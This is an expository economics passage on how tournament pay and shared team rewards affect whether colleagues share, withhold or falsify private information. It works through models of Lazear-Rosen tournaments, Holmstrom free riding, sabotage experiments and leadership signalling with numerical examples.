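# Tournament Pay and Shared Rewards in Teams: How Each Affects the Sharing of Private Information

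## Team production, private information and two ways to pay

Two incentive schemes, or rules that tie pay to results, are common in teams. A tournament pays members by their rank within the team, and a shared reward pays every member according to the team's joint result. Economists have mostly compared the two by how hard they make people work, but the way a firm pays team members also affects whether they share facts and skills that their colleagues could use.

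Suppose a bank asks two analysts, Ada and Boris, to value a shipping company. Ada has read the company's loan contracts and knows that a large debt falls due in March. Boris has spoken to the company's biggest customer and knows that it will not renew its order. An accurate valuation requires both facts, because an analyst who knows only one will value the company too highly.

This is an example of team production. In the classic definition by the economists Alchian and Demsetz, team production uses several resources and "the product is not a sum of separable outputs of each cooperating resource" (quoted in Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux's 2024 survey, *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate*, in the *Journal of Economic Literature*). Here, nobody could say how much of a correct valuation came from knowing about the debt and how much from knowing about the lost order.

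Each analyst's half of the picture is private information, meaning a fact or skill that one member has and the others lack. Boris can share what he knows about the order, withhold it, or falsify it by telling Ada that the customer is staying. A false statement counts as falsification only if the sender knows it is false.

Ada has fewer options than Boris. Her fact is verifiable, because anyone who doubts it can read the loan contract, so she can hide the debt but cannot invent a different one. Boris's fact rests on a phone call that left no record, so Ada cannot check what he tells her. (Contract theorists, including Fleckinger and colleagues, usually call a fact verifiable if a party could prove it in court. Here the word means that the receiver can check the fact, which is what matters between colleagues.) Some facts can be checked only later. If Boris lies and the customer leaves in June,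 Ada will find out then, which may matter to him if they are still working together.

### Three pay schemes

Suppose each analyst writes a separate report, and a correct report is worth 100 to the bank. A piece rate depends only on an analyst's own output, so the bank might pay 100 for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one. In a tournament, the analyst with the better report might get 180 and the other nothing, with a coin toss to settle ties. The prize spread is the difference between the winner's and loser's pay, here 180. Under a shared reward, the analysts split the two reports' total earnings equally.

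| Result | Piece rate | Tournament (average) | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports correct | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Own correct, colleague's wrong | 100 | 180 | 50 |
| Own wrong, colleague's correct | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 90 | 0 |

Fleckinger and colleagues classify pay schemes by how a colleague's failure changes a member's pay when the member's own result is held fixed. In this table, a colleague's failure raises the pay of an analyst with a correct report from 90 to 180 in the tournament, lowers it from 100 to 50 under the shared reward, and doesn't change it under the piece rate. The survey calls these relative, collective and independent performance evaluation, respectively. A tournament is an extreme form of relative evaluation because it uses only the ranking.

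The bank cannot always use all three. If it asked for one joint report, it could not rank the authors or count their output separately, so it would have to pay them on the joint result.

### Dominant strategies and equilibria

Even if both analysts know both facts, each has to decide whether to spend the weekend checking the figures. Checking costs an analyst the equivalent of 40 and raises the chance of a correct report from 30% to 90%. The increase is worth 60 to the bank, so the checking ought to happen. The next table gives each analyst's average pay minus the cost of any checking.

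| Who checks | Piece rate | Tournament | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| Only one | 50 for the checker, 30 for the other | 104 for the checker, 36 for the other | 20 for the checker, 60 for the other |
| Neither | 30 each | 90 each | 30 each |

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the tournament, checking is dominant. If Boris checks, Ada gets 50 by checking and 36 by not checking. If he does not, she gets 104 by checking and 90 by not checking. Under the shared reward, not checking is dominant, since it gives Ada 60 instead of 50 if Boris checks and 30 instead of 20 if he does not.

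A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. When every player has a dominant strategy, those strategies form the equilibrium, so here both analysts check in the tournament and neither checks under the shared reward. The analysts would be better off in the tournament if they could agree to take the weekend off (90 each), and under the shared reward if they could both commit to working (50 each).

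Players do not always have a dominant strategy. Suppose instead that the analysts write a joint report, worth 200 if correct, and split the proceeds. The report is correct 90% of the time if both check, 40% if one does and 30% if neither does. Ada should check if she expects Boris to, since she gets 50 by checking and 40 by idling, but she should idle if she expects him to, since checking would then get her 0 and idling 30. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both check and one in which neither does, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Fleckinger and colleagues find similar patterns in their model. Relative evaluation creates a prisoner's dilemma, a game whose equilibrium leaves the players worse off than another outcome they could reach together, while collective evaluation creates several equilibria, including one in which nobody works.

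### Effort in a tournament

Workers can usually choose how much effort to make, and their results depend partly on luck. Lazear and Rosen (1981) built the standard tournament model on these two assumptions in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*. They wrote about workers investing in skills over a career, but the same mathematics applies to effort on a job.

Ada's output is q₁ = μ₁ + ε₁, where μ₁ is her effort and ε₁ is luck, which averages zero. Boris's is q₂ = μ₂ + ε₂, with luck drawn independently from the same distribution. Effort μ costs C(μ), and each additional unit costs more than the last. The higher output wins a prize W and the lower one gets a smaller prize L, with both prizes fixed in advance. Ada wins if q₁ is greater than q₂, that is, if her lead in effort, μ₁ − μ₂, exceeds the luck difference ε₂ − ε₁. Let G be the cumulative distribution of that luck difference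 and g its density. Then Ada wins with probability G(μ₁ − μ₂), and her expected payoff is

L + (W − L) · G(μ₁ − μ₂) − C(μ₁).

She raises her effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens where C′(μ₁) = (W − L) · g(μ₁ − μ₂). Boris faces the same problem, so in equilibrium the two choose the same effort, the difference is zero, and

C′(μ) = (W − L) · g(0).

The marginal cost of effort equals the prize spread times the density of the luck difference at zero. This density is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when the contestants exert equal effort. The general level of the prizes affects whether anyone enters but not how much effort they exert.

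Suppose a unit of output is worth 10 and effort costs μ²/2, so that the marginal cost of effort is μ and the efficient effort is 10. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), which is about 0.056 for σ = 5. A prize spread of about 177 then produces an effort of 10. Competition between employers pushes the average prize up to the average value of a worker's output, 100, so the winner gets about 189 and the loser about 11. A piece rate of 10 per unit would also lead each analyst to an effort of 10. Lazear and Rosen's main result is that tournaments and piece rates are equally efficient for workers who do not mind risk.

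The spread has to be bigger when luck plays a larger part. At σ = 10 it has to double, to about 354, and the loser would have to pay the bank 77. Too little luck is also a problem, as Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote. At σ = 1 the right spread is only about 35, which leaves a loser's prize of about 82. Ada could then do no work and collect 82, which is more than the 50 she gets on average by working (an average prize of 100 minus 50 worth of effort), so equal efforts of 10 are no longer an equilibrium.

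Even if the two schemes tie, a firm might choose a tournament because, as Lazear and Rosen point out, it can be cheaper to see who did better than to measure by how much. Comparing workers also cancels out luck that affects both contestants equally. This matters to workers who dislike risk, although the all-or-nothing prizes add a risk of their own. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing workers is useful only for what it reveals about each one's effort.

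Lazear and Rosen assume that contestants neither communicate nor collude and do not know who their opponents are. No contestant has information that an opponent could use, so the model does not address sharing. Still, Ada's chance of winning depends only on the gap between her output and Boris's, so a one-unit drop in his output raises her chance as much as a one-unit increase in her own.

### Effort under a shared reward

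The same 1982 article by Holmstrom contains the central result on shared rewards. It concerns teams whose members' payments must add up exactly to the team's output, a requirement called budget balance. A partnership that divides all its earnings is an example. If the partners cannot see one another's effort and can only divide the total, no way of dividing it gets everyone to work as hard as they should.

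Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the article, gives a short version of the argument. Let x be the team's output in money, which depends on everyone's effort. Member i puts in effort aᵢ at a cost of vᵢ(aᵢ) and receives sᵢ(x). For the team as a whole, each member should work until the last bit of effort adds to output exactly what it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

A member who looks only at their own pay stops where

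sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations can hold for every member only if sᵢ′(x) = 1 for every i, meaning that each member gets all of every extra pound the team earns. But if the payments always add up to x, the marginal shares add up to 1. In a team of two or more, at least one member therefore has a marginal share below 1 and works too little.

Free riding is working too little because others get part of the benefit. With the numbers used above, if Ada and Boris split their joint earnings equally, each gets 5 for a unit of output worth 10, so each chooses an effort of 5 instead of 10. Each is then left with 37.5 after the cost of effort, down from 50. In a team of ten, equal shares would reduce each member's effort to 1.

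The short proof works only for smooth sharing rules, as Border warns, but the result holds without that restriction. When output falls, nobody can tell who slacked, so a rule that deters slacking has to cut everyone's pay by enough to deter each member. In a team of n, total pay would have to fall by about n times the lost output, but under budget balance it can fall only by the lost output.

The result depends on members being able to cut their effort a little at a time. In the joint-report example the analysts also split everything, but it was still an equilibrium for both to check, because each could only check fully or not at all and one idle analyst did a lot of damage.

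Holmstrom's remedy is to drop budget balance. Suppose the bank pays Ada and Boris 60 each if their joint output reaches the efficient value of 200 and nothing if it falls short. The full work costs each of them 50, so each gains 10 by doing it and nothing by slacking. The remaining 80 has to go to someone outside the pair. Otherwise, after a bad year, the two would be tempted to share whatever they had produced. Holmstrom saw this as a reason to have an owner at all and as an advantage of firms with partly separate owners over partnerships. But any bad luck would wipe out both analysts' pay, and both doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither can profitably reach 200 alone.

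### Effort and disclosure

Economists have studied effort far more than disclosure, and disclosure fits poorly as a kind of effort. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), does not use "effort" literally, so one could try to count telling a colleague something as one more burdensome action that the employer cannot see. But telling Boris about the debt takes Ada almost no work, and it mainly affects what Boris can then produce. Holmström mentions the problem in passing, noting that comparing people who work together harms cooperation or invites collusion.

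The survey by Fleckinger and colleagues is the place to start on the wider choice between competition and cooperation. Their basic rule is to pay for whichever result is the best evidence that a worker worked. In the example with two separate reports, suppose a little shared luck makes the analysts slightly more likely to be right or wrong together, adding two percentage points to the chance that both are right and taking two off the chance that Ada alone is right. If Boris checks his figures, Ada alone is right 7% of the time when she checks hers and 1% when she does not. Both are right 83% of the time when she checks and 29% when she does not. Being right alone is therefore much stronger evidence of work, so a relative scheme gets effort more cheaply.

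Collective pay does better when one member's effort makes another's more productive, when members care about equal pay, and when colleagues can see each other's work over a long period and hold each other accountable for it. Independent pay becomes more attractive when people can leave with the firm's clients or are working mainly for their reputation outside it. Ada and Boris's two halves of a valuation clearly make each other more productive, which would favour a shared reward, but the survey's argument is about complementary *efforts*, and it devotes only one paragraph to help and sabotage between colleagues.

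A few models combine private information with unobserved effort. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) starts from the two known solutions to free riding, an outsider who breaks the budget and long-run relationships in which members keep their promises of bonuses. It then examines whether a team that works together repeatedly can solve the information and effort problems together. *How to share it out* (2017) models a team whose leader knows something the other members need. An uneven rule for dividing the output gets the leader to tell the truth and everyone to work efficiently, while still balancing the budget. Holmstrom's result does not apply because payments depend on a measure of members' effort, possibly a rough one, as well as on total output.

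## Why rank-based pay rewards withholding

Suppose Ada and Boris compete in the tournament that Lazear and Rosen analysed. If Ada tells Boris about the debt, his output rises by b units whatever effort he makes. She then wins only if her lead in effort exceeds the luck difference by at least b, so her chance of winning drops from G(μ₁ − μ₂) to G(μ₁ − μ₂ − b). If the two work equally hard, it drops from one half to G(−b).

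For a small b, that drop is about b · g(0), where g(0) is again the density of the luck difference at zero. Losing instead of winning costs Ada the prize spread, W − L. Telling Boris may also cost her some time or trouble, k. Her expected loss from sharing is therefore about

(W − L) · g(0) · b + k.

In the earlier example, a unit of output was worth 10, luck had a standard deviation of 5 and the spread was 177. If Ada tells Boris a fact that adds one unit to his output, her chance of winning falls from 50% to about 44% and her expected pay falls by about 10. Under a piece rate, Boris's output has no effect on her pay, so she loses only k. If k is the effort of a five-minute conversation, she will tell him even if she likes him only a little. In the tournament, she would have to like him enough to give up about 10 for every unit she adds to his output.

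### The same incentive drives effort and secrecy

The contestants choose their effort where C′(μ) = (W − L) · g(0). Sharing also costs Ada (W − L) · g(0) per unit of b, because only the gap between the two outputs matters. The bank therefore cannot use the spread to encourage effort without discouraging sharing. If it halves the spread, each analyst's effort falls from 10 to 5, and the cost of sharing falls from 10 to 5 per unit of b.

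When the bank sets the spread to get the efficient effort, (W − L) · g(0) equals the value of a unit of output. Sharing a small fact then lowers Ada's expected prize by the fact's entire value to the bank. The bank gets the extra output, and Boris's expected prize rises only by as much as Ada's falls, so he cannot pay her enough to leave them both better off.

Swapping facts does not help either. If Boris tells Ada something equally useful, the gap between them closes and each has the same chance of winning as before, but both have spent effort on telling. Once Boris has told her, Ada does better to keep her own fact, because her chance of winning is then G(b) instead of one half. Withholding is a dominant strategy for a contestant who cares only about this year's pay and does not expect to need the other's help again.

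For large facts, the formula exaggerates Ada's loss from sharing, because her chance of winning can fall at most from one half to zero. A fact that adds 20 units to Boris's output is worth 200 to the bank and costs Ada about 88, so the bank could afford to compensate her, for example by adding a team bonus to the prizes.

If Ada shares her fact before the two start work, both also work less. A fact worth five units gives Boris a clear lead, so the contest is less close and both cut their effort from 10 to about 7.8. Working less is worth about 20 to Ada, which reduces her loss from 46 to 26. But the pair's total output is then only 20.6, compared with 20 if she had kept quiet and 25 if both had kept their effort at 10.

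### Withholding and sabotage

A contestant can also damage a rival's work. Lazear (1989) argued in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, narrower pay differences reduce uncooperative behaviour, so some narrowing is efficient. In that model, as Stewart (1995) explains in *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality*, a larger winning prize encourages sabotage as well as effort. A flat salary would remove both incentives, so the firm keeps the tournament but offers a smaller prize than it would if sabotage were impossible.

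Field data on sabotage are scarce because saboteurs hide what they do, so Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, studied it in a laboratory with 336 students. Each group of one principal (the employer) and three agents stayed together for 30 rounds. The principal chose the total wages (300 or 600) and one of five prize spreads from 0 to 192. Each agent then chose a level of effort and a level of sabotage. Each unit of effort raised the agent's own output by one, and each unit of sabotage lowered both rivals' outputs by one. A random number from −60 to +60 was added to each agent's output, and the agent with the highest output won.

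An extra unit of effort and an extra unit of sabotage each raise an agent's chance of winning by 1/120. A self-interested agent therefore increases both until the last unit of each costs 1/120 of the spread. Effort e cost e²/70 and sabotage s cost s²/20, so effort should be 7/24 of the spread and sabotage 1/12 of it. At the largest spread, effort would be 56 and sabotage 16. Each agent would lose 32 units to the other two agents' sabotage and average 24 units of output.

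Effort and sabotage both increased with the wage spread, but less than predicted. Each extra unit of spread raised sabotage by 0.041, against a predicted 0.083, and effort by 0.110, against a predicted 0.292. When the instructions used neutral words, sabotage averaged 5.7 under flat pay and 11.0 in tournaments. Money cannot explain the sabotage under flat pay, since nobody there gained by harming a colleague. Higher total wages raised effort by about 9 units but had no clear effect on sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that agents repaid generous principals with more effort, which also helped them win, rather than with less sabotage.

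The students sabotaged less when the instructions described a workplace and used the word "sabotage" (7.1 on average, down from 9.5), but the difference was only weakly significant. Sabotage fell to 4.4 when the four players could send each other messages. Many of these groups agreed on flat pay, and principals chose it 60% of the time, compared with 29% without messages. In a version where sabotage was impossible, principals chose a tournament about 85% of the time, up from 59%.

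Harbring and Irlenbusch count concealing information and passing on false information as forms of sabotage, but participants in their experiment had to actively choose sabotage and pay for it. They made sabotage more expensive than effort, reasoning that a saboteur also has to cover it up. In the theory, the rising cost of sabotage limits how much of it contestants do. Withholding has no such limit, because keeping quiet takes no effort and saves Ada the trouble of telling. A self-interested contestant therefore withholds everything useful, however small the prize spread.

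Withholding is also harder to detect than sabotage. If someone deletes Boris's spreadsheet, the bank can look for the culprit. If Boris overlooks the debt, the bank has to find out that Ada knew about it and that she knew he did not. She can say she assumed he had read the loan contracts.

For these reasons, Lazear's remedy of a smaller pay spread works less well against withholding than against sabotage. Each cut in the spread reduces sabotage, but it gives nobody a reason to share. It only makes it easier for friendship or professional pride to outweigh the loss from sharing. Stewart describes a model by Garvey and Swan that treats cooperation as negative sabotage and similarly finds that a pure tournament gives workers a reason to work but not to cooperate. In their solution, a manager who likes a harmonious workplace has some discretion over pay and raises the base wage, which encourages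 cooperation. The owner keeps the manager from being too generous by having the firm carry enough debt that overpaying workers could bankrupt it.

Workers also differ in how willing they are to harm a rival. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi distinguish aggressive "hawks" from cooperative "doves" and find that large Japanese firms kept pay differences small among younger workers to limit the harm done by hawks.

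### When lying pays

Lying can reduce a rival's output below what it would be if the information were simply withheld. Suppose Boris falsely tells Ada that the shipping company's biggest customer is staying, and the error lowers her output by d units. His expected prize rises by about (W − L) · g(0) · d, or 10 per unit in the example. Under a piece rate, he would gain nothing from the same lie. A tournament therefore rewards lying if the rival cannot check the claim, acts on it and cannot punish the liar later.

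Ada can work this out too. Suppose that the customer is equally likely to stay or leave, and that her valuation has to assume one or the other. Some colleagues always tell the truth, and the rest lie whenever they would gain from it. If the liars always lied, Ada would be right half the time if she ignored what she heard, and as often as colleagues are honest if she believed it. If she thinks that more than half of her colleagues are honest, she should therefore believe Boris, which lets him gain by lying.

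If most colleagues would lie, Ada would do better to assume the opposite of what they say, and the liars would then gain by sometimes telling the truth. The lying settles at a rate where colleagues' claims carry no information, so Ada ignores them. Boris then gains nothing by lying, but an honest colleague cannot warn her either. Distrust matters less for verifiable facts. Ada can show Boris the loan contract whether or not he trusts her, but the tournament gives her a reason to withhold it.

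### Sharing before a contest

Contestants also have private information about themselves, such as how much they want the prize or how easily the work comes to them. This information helps a rival decide how hard to try, though it doesn't help the rival do the job. *Information Sharing in Contests* (Kovenock, Morath and Münster, 2015) asks when two competing firms would share it, with races to develop a product, advertising battles and bids for government contracts in mind. The aircraft maker EADS, for example, spent $200 million competing for a US Air Force tanker contract that it lost.

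Kovenock and colleagues use an all-pay auction, a contest in which the higher effort always wins and both sides bear the cost of their effort. Firms share hard evidence, so they cannot lie, and each commits to sharing or withholding its information before learning it. They consider both independent values, where one firm's value of winning does not depend on the other's, and common values, where the prize is worth the same to both and each has part of the evidence about its worth. The results for independent values also hold if the prize is worth the same to both and the private information is about how costly effort is, which is closer to the case of two colleagues who differ in skill.

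Suppose that Ada and Boris are the contestants and that each one's value of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other's. The formulas in the article then give Ada these average gains, after subtracting the cost of her effort:

| | Boris shares | Boris withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada shares | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| Ada withholds | 22.7 | 16.7 |

Sharing is strictly dominated, meaning that Ada does better to withhold whatever Boris does. Suppose winning is worth 80 to Ada, and Boris has revealed that it is worth 60 to him. He will never make an effort above 60, so she can be sure of winning with an effort of 60, for a gain of 20. Her expected gain would also be 20 if he knew her value. With a value of 60 or a little less, her expected gain would be zero if he knew it, but positive if he didn't.

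Suppose Boris has kept quiet and Ada reveals that winning is worth 80 to her. He gives up if winning is worth less than about 29 to him, and otherwise competes hard enough to use up her gain. She can expect about 23, compared with 32 if she had said nothing.

The table also shows that the contestants do no better when both share than when both withhold. They would therefore be indifferent to an agreement to share information only if both consent, and such an agreement can arise in equilibrium. Both prefer the agreement if they dislike risk and their aversion to a given gamble does not grow as they get richer. Both can also prefer it if one of them typically has much more to gain. If Ada's value ranges from 0 to 100 and Boris's from 0 to a higher limit, he wants an agreement, and she accepts one only if that limit is above 200.

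An employer who wants effort has reason to dislike an agreement to share. In the example, each contestant's average effort falls from 16.7 to 13.9 when both reveal how much they value the prize. The weaker contestant, who values it less, often makes no effort, and the stronger one can ease off. The weaker one also sometimes wins, which never happens when neither shares.

With common values, contestants do not agree to share information. Suppose the prize is worth the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, and each contestant knows one of them. If neither shares, each makes an average effort of 16.7 and gains 8.3 on average. If both share, they know exactly what the prize is worth and neither has an advantage, so they compete until their combined effort equals the prize's value on average. Average effort rises to 25 each and the gains disappear. The employer would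 therefore want the information shared, but the contestants would refuse. Kovenock and colleagues conclude that contestants may share too much when values are independent and too little when they are common, at least where their effort benefits others.

Contestants still have no reason to share their information if they wait to decide until they know it. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody reveals anything, and another in which everybody does because each would take silence as a sign that the other will be hard to beat and would compete fiercely. But even in the second equilibrium, contestants are exactly indifferent between revealing their information and withholding it.

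### Prizes, luck and the number of rivals

Ada's loss from sharing is proportional to the prize spread if the variability of luck is fixed. If the spread is fixed, she loses less by sharing when luck varies more, because a small change in Boris's output is less likely to decide the contest. If the standard deviation of luck doubles from 5 to 10 and the spread stays at 177, Ada's loss per unit falls from 10 to 5, but her effort also falls. If the bank then doubles the spread to restore her effort, her loss returns to 10. More variable luck therefore encourages sharing only if the employer accepts less effort.

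Sharing costs the most when the contestants are evenly matched. If Ada's expected output is already ten units above Boris's, telling him a fact worth one unit costs her about 3.7, compared with 10 if they were even. The cost is also about 3.7 if she is ten units behind, where it is low because she will probably lose anyway.

The loss from telling one rival a fact shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that n equally matched people compete for one winner's prize and that one more unit of output raises a contestant's chance of winning by m. Only gaps in output count, so one more unit for every rival lowers that chance by m, and one more unit for a single rival lowers it by m/(n − 1). If the bank sets the spread to induce efficient effort, (W − L) · m is again the value of a unit of output. Telling one rival a fact therefore lowers the teller's expected pay by only 1/(n − 1) of the value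 the fact creates.

With ten analysts, the bank needs a spread of about 325 to get an effort of 10 from each. If Ada tells one colleague a fact that raises his output by a unit, the bank gains 10 and she loses about 1.1. She still has no financial reason to speak, but a small favour, or the hope of one, could now persuade her. If she tells all nine, the bank gains 90 and she loses 10. Even if she tells only Boris, he may pass the fact on, and her loss gets closer to 10 as more colleagues find out.

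When an act affects every rival at once, the number of contestants need not matter. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's model, each unit of sabotage hits all the rivals, and under the distribution of luck they assume, m stays the same however many people compete. They report that tournament size had virtually no effect on behaviour in their earlier experiments.

The employer chooses whom each worker is ranked against. Ada loses only k by helping someone whose output never affects her rank, so the bank could rank her against analysts in another office and let her share freely with Boris. But a bad year for shipping hurts both Ada and Boris and not an analyst who covers supermarkets, so comparing Ada with that analyst would cancel out less of the luck in her results.

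## Why shared rewards do not guarantee honest sharing

Under a shared reward, Ada gains when Boris does well. Suppose the two split their joint earnings equally, and she tells him a fact that adds one unit, worth 10, to his output. Her pay rises by 5, whereas in the tournament telling him the same fact cost her about 10. She will therefore tell him as long as doing so costs her less than 5.

In a team of n members who split everything equally, Ada receives only 1/n of a colleague's improvement. If the fact is worth v to the team and telling costs her k, she shares it when

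v/n > k.

The team gains whenever a fact's value to it, v, is greater than k, the value of the time a member spends explaining it. But in a team of n that splits rewards equally, the member receives only v/n, so she withholds facts worth between k and nk. Suppose v is 10 and k is 3. She will explain the fact in a team of two or three, but not in a team of four, where her share is only 2.50. If all four members have such a fact and all four explain, each ends up 7 better off than if none did. Yet withholding is a dominant strategy, because it saves a member 3 and loses her 2.50 whatever the others do.

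Economists call this a public good problem because everyone benefits from a contribution, but only the contributor gives something up to make it. In *Knowledge-Sharing Dilemmas*, Cabrera and Cabrera (2002) analysed knowledge sharing inside firms this way. They suggested changing the payoffs, convincing people that their contributions make a difference, and strengthening their sense of belonging to the group.

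Team size matters less if one message can reach everybody. If Ada sends a single email that raises each colleague's output by one unit, her share of the gain is 5 in a team of two and 9 in a team of ten, because more colleagues benefit. Large teams should therefore have more trouble getting members to give help that takes time for each recipient, such as teaching a skill, than getting them to share news.

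### Exaggerating to make a partner work harder

Ada also cares how hard Boris works. Because he free rides, he puts in 5 units of effort instead of 10. Each additional unit pays Ada 5 and costs her nothing, so she gains from telling him anything that makes him work harder, whether or not it is true.

Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, studied how someone with this temptation can still get others to follow her. In a two-person version of the model, output equals productivity times the pair's total effort, each person's effort costs half its square, and only Ada knows the productivity. Suppose it is 10. If she reports this and Boris believes her, each works 5 and output is 100. Each then receives half the output, 50, minus an effort cost of 12.5, which leaves 37.5.

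If she reports 12 and Boris believes her, he works 6. Output rises to 110, and Ada gets 55 − 12.5 = 42.5. Boris gets 55 − 18 = 37, slightly less than if she had told the truth. Ada gains another 2.5 for each extra point of productivity that Boris believes in. She would therefore claim the highest figure he might accept, whatever the true figure was. Wallis, Dollery and Ho (2002) explain in *Leadership and Economic Theory* that in Hermalin's model the other workers realise the leader would always announce the maximum, so they ignore the announcement.

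If Boris believed Ada's lie, the pair would be better off by 4.5 in total, because he was doing too little to begin with. The pair loses when he can't trust what she says. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be 6 or 14. If Boris could trust Ada, he would put in 3 units of effort in the bad case and 7 in the good one. Since he can't, he puts in 5 every time, and the pair loses an average of 6 per project.

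In *At the Helm, Kirk or Spock?*, Hermalin argues that leaders are tempted to hide bad news behind upbeat rhetoric and that rational followers know it. But if the rhetoric sways some of the team, the rational followers become less pessimistic when they hear it.

Evidence would help. If Ada had a document that proved the productivity, she would show it in the good case, and Boris would take silence to mean the bad case, but only if he was sure she had the document. Pay can also solve the problem. *How to share it out* shows that a rule based partly on a ranking of the members' efforts removes the gain from exaggerating.

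### Leading by example

Hermalin's own solution is for the leader to work first, where the others can see her. Boris ignores Ada's claim that productivity is high, but he can learn from watching her work long hours, because they would not be worth it to her if productivity were low.

Zhou (2012), in *Economics of Leadership and Hierarchy*, does the calculation for a team of three, and the same method works for two. Suppose Boris expects Ada's effort to be m times the true productivity. When he sees her effort x, he infers a productivity of x/m and sets his own effort to half of that. Each unit of Ada's effort therefore brings 1/(2m) units from him, so she works more than she otherwise would. His expectation is correct only if m = ½ + 1/(4m), which gives m ≈ 0.81. With a productivity of 10, Ada's effort is 8.09, and Boris correctly infers the productivity and sets his effort to 5.

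| | Ada's effort | Boris's effort | Ada's gain | Boris's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know productivity is 10 | 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Boris believes a report of 12 | 5 | 6 | 42.5 | 37 | 79.5 |
| Ada works first and Boris watches | 8.09 | 5 | 32.7 | 53.0 | 85.7 |
| Both work efficiently | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ada no longer gains by exaggerating. To make Boris believe in a productivity of 12, she would have to work 9.71, and she would get 31.4 instead of 32.7. If she worked only her usual 5, he would infer a productivity of about 6 and work 3.09, which would leave her with 28.

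The pair does better than if Boris had known the productivity, because Ada's need to convince him offsets some of her free riding. But Boris gets the benefit, and Ada is worse off than if he had known, so she might want a larger share for going first.

Zhou asks who should watch whom. In a team of three with equal shares and a productivity of 10, the total gain is about 83 if everyone knows the productivity and 100 if one informed member, the leader, works first while the other two watch. It rises to about 114 if the second member watches the leader and the third can watch only the second, because the second member then also has someone to convince. This works only if the third member cannot see the leader. The best possible total is 150.

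A leader can also make a sacrifice, for example by buying food for colleagues who work late. This only transfers money, so it doesn't directly raise the team's total, but it can make the leader's claim believable. *Leadership in Teams* reports an experiment on both sacrifice and leading by example. When leaders led by example, followers who worked hard were mostly reciprocating the leader's effort rather than responding to it as a signal. Leaders could signal truthfully by giving up part of their own payoff.

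Boris can infer from a colleague's long hours that the work is worth doing, but not that a debt falls due in March. Leading by example therefore suits information about how worthwhile effort is, but most of what colleagues know about a task is more specific than that.

### Hiding a success

Ada may also keep good news to herself if it would make Boris stop working. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014) analyse two partners on a joint project with a deadline in *Delay and Deadlines*. Neither partner can see the other's work, and more work makes a breakthrough more likely. A first breakthrough adds more value than a second, and each day of delay lowers both partners' payoffs. Either partner can end the search at any time and go ahead with the project. Partners can prove that they have had a breakthrough, but not that they haven't.

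One of their examples is a pair of entrepreneurs raising money. Suppose Ada and Boris leave the bank to start a company and each looks for an investor. A full week of searching lowers the searcher's payoff by 6 and has about a 10% chance of success. The first investor is worth 100 to each partner, and the second is worth another 40. Each week of delay lowers each partner's payoff by 1.

Searching for a first investor is worth about 10 a week to the searcher, which is more than it costs. Searching for a second is worth only 4, so neither partner will knowingly do it, even though a second investor would be worth 80 to them together. If Ada finds an investor and tells Boris, he stops searching and they launch. If she doesn't tell him, she can stop searching while he continues, which is worth about 4 a week to her and costs her 1 in delay. She therefore says nothing until the deadline.

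Boris knows that Ada may have found an investor without telling him, and he may have done the same to her. As the weeks pass, each thinks it more likely that the other has already succeeded, so further searching looks less worthwhile. With these numbers, a partner without an investor will search full-time for about 11 weeks. By then each has a two-thirds chance of having succeeded, and there is a 44% chance that both have found an investor and neither has told the other.

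When the deadline is more than about 27 weeks away, the partners share their successes but work little. Each searches at a sixth of full speed, hoping that the other will succeed first. Whoever finds an investor announces it at once, because they would lose more than they gained by waiting for such a slow partner. Once about 27 weeks remain, a partner who finds an investor keeps it secret.

The partners do best with a deadline of about 11 weeks, which gives each an expected gain of about 56. A longer deadline, up to 27 weeks, adds delay without making them search more. If each could see the other's successes immediately, they would gain at most 40 each, because both would hold back until about the last five weeks. Working at full effort until they had two investors would give them 70 each.

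Campbell and colleagues prove in general that, with the best deadline for each case, partners are better off when they can hide their successes. A partner who hides a success can rest while the other works, which is an extra reward for succeeding, so partners would lose by promising to report every success. The exception is when the deadline is too short. Partners then work hard anyway, so if a second breakthrough is not worth the effort to the pair, hiding the first only causes delay.

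The result holds only if a second success is worth less than the first. This is not true of Ada and Boris's facts about the shipping company, because a valuation needs both. Boris's enquiries become more valuable once he hears that Ada has found the debt, so she has no reason to hide it from him.

### Hiding bad news about the chosen project

Teams usually choose a project before starting work, and doubts about the choice can reduce motivation. Blanes i Vidal and Möller (2016), in *Project selection and execution in teams*, study members who pick a project together and then each decide how hard to work on it. A working-paper version, *Decision–Making and Implementation in Teams*, gives the example of two co-authors who expect project A to do better than project B. One of them hears seminar comments that make B look better than A, but worse than A had looked before. Telling the other author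 would move them to the better project but reduce their enthusiasm.

Suppose that a successful paper is worth 100, which Ada and Boris split equally, and that working on it costs an author 9. The chance of success is the project's quality multiplied by 10% if neither works, 45% if one does and 80% if both do. The world is equally likely to favour either project:

| | Quality of A | Quality of B |
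|---|---|---|
| World favours A | 1 | 0 |
| World favours B | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.125 |

With no further information, they choose A. Each author's work then raises the chance of success by 21 percentage points, which is worth 10.5 to that author, so both work. Nobody will work on B, even if conditions favour it, because at a quality of 0.25 an author's work adds 8.75 points, which would be worth less than 9 even to someone who kept the whole reward.

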